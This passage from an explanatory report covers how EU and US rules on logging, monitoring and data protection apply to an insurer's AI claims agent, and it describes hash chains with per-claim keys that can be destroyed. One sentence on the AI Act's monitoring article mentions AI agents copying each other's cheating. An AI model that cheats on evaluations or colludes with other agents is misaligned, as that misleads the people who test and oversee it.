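The European Commission's *Article 72* supports repeated evaluation by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which might cover agents that copy each other's cheating. The article sets no test interval, sample size or error rate. It also makes the provider responsible for this monitoring, although it is the insurer that has the claims and the adjusters who know the right answers.

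The act's one clear trigger for re-evaluation is a "substantial modification", after which a provider must repeat the formal conformity assessment. This means either a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment, or a change to the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by describing future updates in the first one. Whether that makes updates safer depends on how thoroughly the provider tests them.

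### New dates, and systems already in use

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reasons were delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. It also did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, but that article depends on a definition of "high-risk" that doesn't apply yet, so it probably has no practical effect until that definition applies.

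The regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin. For some Annex I products, the Commission may limit individual duties, including logging, where product law already gives equal protection.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service before the relevant date. If a provider sells its first premium agent in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the logging rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

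This rule gives providers a reason to freeze a system, but freezing doesn't keep it accurate. All four frozen hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed became less well calibrated. A provider that replaces the model inside its agent would probably lose the exemption, though the regulation doesn't define a significant change in design. To rely on the exemption, a provider needs evidence that the design has stayed the same, which a record of versions would supply.

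The regulation also gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, new powers over some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order such a provider to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance, and can seal records during an inspection. National authorities generally still supervise deployers such as the insurer.

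### Standards still in draft

A company that follows a harmonised standard, written at the European Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law, but only once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft at the end of 2025. So was prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026, EU legislators were still citing late standards as a reason for delay. A provider that designs its log now could find that the final standards require different fields.

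NIST's drafts leave gaps too. *Auditable Claims* examined the versions current in September 2026. The draft NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of data sets and models and leaves whole systems for later. A document that followed it would describe the insurer's model but not the €1,000 limit, the prompts or the payment tool. The paper's first author has asked NIST to have developers document tool descriptions together with the model, and to have evaluators record exactly what they tested. Another draft, NIST AI 200-2, warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for the quality an evaluator wants to measure.

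Unlike the AI Act, the IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but it binds only people who choose to implement it. The draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The security organisation OWASP asks for those details in its 2026 list of risks for AI agents.

### Older rules for particular industries

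Some industries had stricter rules on records long before AI agents existed. In the US, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to keep most of the records it covers for three or six years. It used to require write-once storage for electronic records, but since an amendment adopted in 2022, brokers may instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and that can recreate the original. The system must also verify automatically that its storage process is complete and accurate. This check can catch a record that went missing on its way to the archive, but not one that nobody created.

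The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule 21 CFR Part 11 applies to records that US medicines law requires, such as a drug factory's production data. Under the rule, companies must keep a secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trail in which changes don't hide earlier entries. They must also validate their systems, but the rule sets no interval for repeating the validation. In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would not normally enforce some of the audit trail and validation requirements, though other rules on the same records still apply.

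The FDA's rules for AI in medical devices concentrate on testing. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the updates it intends to make, how it will test each one and the risks each could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, provided they pass the planned tests. An insurer could ask its AI provider for a similar agreement that fixes the tests and pass marks before any update.

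New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require a log or a test of whether the tool picks good candidates.

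UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a data recorder. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation, but the recorder may overwrite the oldest entries when it's full. EU law also requires new cars to have a crash recorder, which stores anonymised data from just before, during and after a collision.

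The bike insurer probably falls under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. DORA's detailed rules require firms to protect logs against tampering and deletion, and to detect failures in logging. Firms must also test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and claims handling is probably such a function. These tests check for security holes and poor recovery from failures, so an agent could pass them all and still underpay claims for stolen bikes.

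| Rule | Protected record | Repeated testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Log required, protection not specified | Lifelong monitoring by the provider, no fixed tests |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes | Only of the storage process |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes | Validation, no fixed interval |
| FDA change control plans | Not part of the plan | For every planned update |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Yearly, for bias only |
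| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, but old entries may be overwritten | Not in the recorder rules |
| DORA | Yes | Yearly, for security and resilience |

Of these rules, only DORA clearly requires both a protected record and repeated tests, and its tests don't measure whether decisions are right. A manufacturer of an AI medical device may have to do both under separate FDA rules. If the insurer measured its agent's error rate, it would be for its own reasons or because a supervisor asked.

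### Erasure and storage limits

An append-only log of claims is full of personal data, such as names, bank accounts, photographs and sometimes medical details. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in force with two narrow exceptions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

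Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also demand that it erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to hold them. This right has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so the e-bike customer couldn't force the insurer to erase the record of the claim in the middle of the dispute. Once nobody can sue over the claim and no law requires the record, the insurer can no longer rely on those exceptions.

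German road traffic law offers a workable model. Data stored by automated cars must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The insurer could likewise set a normal deletion date for each claim's records and suspend deletion if somebody complains. The normal period would need to be long enough for complaints to arrive.

Shorter retention periods make repeated evaluation harder, because a replay requires the customer's documents. The insurer could keep the e-bike case as a test by replacing the customer, account and receipt with invented ones and leaving the product, dates and contract terms unchanged. The altered claim would be useful only if it triggered the same error in the old version of the agent.

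The conflict between privacy and permanent logs is sharper in tests for discrimination. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its agent underpays customers of a particular ethnic origin. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, even for systems that aren't high-risk, but only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may have access. The insurer therefore can't put the test file in a permanent log, but it could log the result and a hash of the file. The ban on access may also keep out an independent evaluator, unless that person works inside the insurer's systems and counts as part of its staff.

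### Destroying the key and keeping the hash

The usual technical answer is to keep personal content out of the hash chain altogether. For the e-bike claim, it could work like this:

1. The recorder takes the content of an entry, such as the customer's name, the account and the €1,280, and adds a long random number.
2. It computes a hash of the two together and puts only this hash into the chain, along with the entry's number, the time and the type of action.
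3. It encrypts the content and the random number with a key made for this claim, and stores the result in a separate database.
4. It stores the key in a third place, to which few people have access.
5. When the retention period ends, the insurer destroys the key and every copy of it, and deletes the encrypted content where it can.
6. The hash stays in the chain, so the remaining entries and the anchors still pass their checks.

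After the fifth step, a reader can see that the insurer recorded a payment at 10:43 on 3 March, but not who received it or how much it was. Encrypted copies may survive on old backup tapes that are hard to edit, but destroying the key makes them unreadable.

As long as the random number is unknown, nobody can check guesses about an entry against its hash. Without it, somebody who knew everything in an entry except the sum, and knew that the sum was at most €1,000, would have only about 100,000 possible amounts in euros and cents to try. A computer can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches.

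Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar separation but compute their keys instead of generating each one at random. A master secret produces a key K<sub>t</sub> for each batch of entries, and this produces a key k<sub>t,i</sub> for each entry:

K<sub>t</sub> = HKDF(master, batch number)

k<sub>t,i</sub> = HKDF(K<sub>t</sub>, entry number)

HKDF is a standard function that derives new keys from an old one and can't feasibly be reversed. The insurer would have to guard only one master secret, but erasure becomes harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone who holds the batch key can compute the entry's key again. Destroying the batch key is likewise not enough while the master secret exists, because the master secret can restore it. A batch of 100 entries would also contain several customers' claims,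 so to erase one customer's claim, the insurer would have to encrypt the other customers' claims again under new keys before it destroyed the batch key.

A separate random key for each claim avoids this. Each key is 32 bytes, so 10,000 claims a month add only 320 kilobytes. It is harder to make sure that no forgotten backup of the key store survives, and that the provider has also deleted its copies of what the agent sent to the model.

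The insurer could also destroy a key to get rid of evidence. If it destroyed the key to the e-bike claim the day after the complaint, its chain would still pass every check, but an auditor could no longer tell which contract terms the agent had used. The insurer should log each destruction in advance, with the reason and the names of two people who approved it, and block the destruction of keys for any claim under dispute. An auditor could then look for keys that the insurer destroyed early.

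### Showing an auditor only some entries

Separate keys also let the insurer open part of its log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those entries, hashes their content and compares the results with the hashes in the anchored log. If the hashes match, the insurer hasn't altered the entries since anchoring them. The other 997 stay unreadable because an entry's key reveals nothing about the other keys.

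The auditor should choose the entries, because an insurer could leave out every doubtful payment and each entry it showed would still pass. Since the chain lists all the entry numbers, the auditor can draw 300 at random and ask for their keys. If the insurer can't produce a key, the auditor should report that as a finding.

The design protects the other customers only while the insurer decides which keys to release. A court that orders the insurer to hand over a batch key can read everything in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy but have not built them. The insurer could then prove, for example, that a payment was below €1,000 without revealing the sum.

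### The log as surveillance of staff

Timings of each adjuster's decisions help show whether an overlooked error was the adjuster's fault, but a manager could also use them to rank adjusters by speed or question someone about a slow afternoon. The GDPR protects employees as well as customers, so the insurer needs a lawful basis for recording the timings and can't freely reuse them for other purposes.

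Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 2(11) lets EU countries keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Annex III lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. If the insurer used an AI program to rate its adjusters from the log, that program could be high-risk even though the claims agent is not.

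The insurer could log pseudonyms and keep the list matching them to real names with someone outside the claims department, who opens it only for a specific dispute. In a team of six, though, this gives limited protection, because anyone with the shift rota can probably work out who approved a payment at 10:42.

Deleting the timings early would limit misuse, but it could hurt the adjusters. If the insurer deletes timings after three months and a customer complains after five, Adjuster 7 can no longer show that the daily quota left forty seconds for each claim. Hourly totals for the whole team would preserve much of that defence and reveal less about individuals, so the insurer could keep those for longer.

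### What remains legally unsettled

It's uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. France's data protection authority said in 2018 that making data on a blockchain inaccessible comes close to erasing them, but it did not treat the two as equivalent.

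The leftover hash may itself be personal data. In a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. It matters whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. By that reasoning, an auditor who holds only the hourly anchors probably has no personal data. The insurer is in a weaker position because it can match the payment time still in the entry, 10:43 on 3 March, to a recipient on its bank statement. It could reduce the risk by storing only the date in the chain and encrypting the exact time, though investigators would lose the exact time once the key is destroyed.

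It is also unclear how the AI Act's six-month minimum fits with the GDPR. Articles 19 and 26 apply the minimum unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The insurer will have to choose a period for the premium agent's logs, record its reasons, and be ready to defend the choice both to a customer who wants the data deleted and to one who needs it as evidence.
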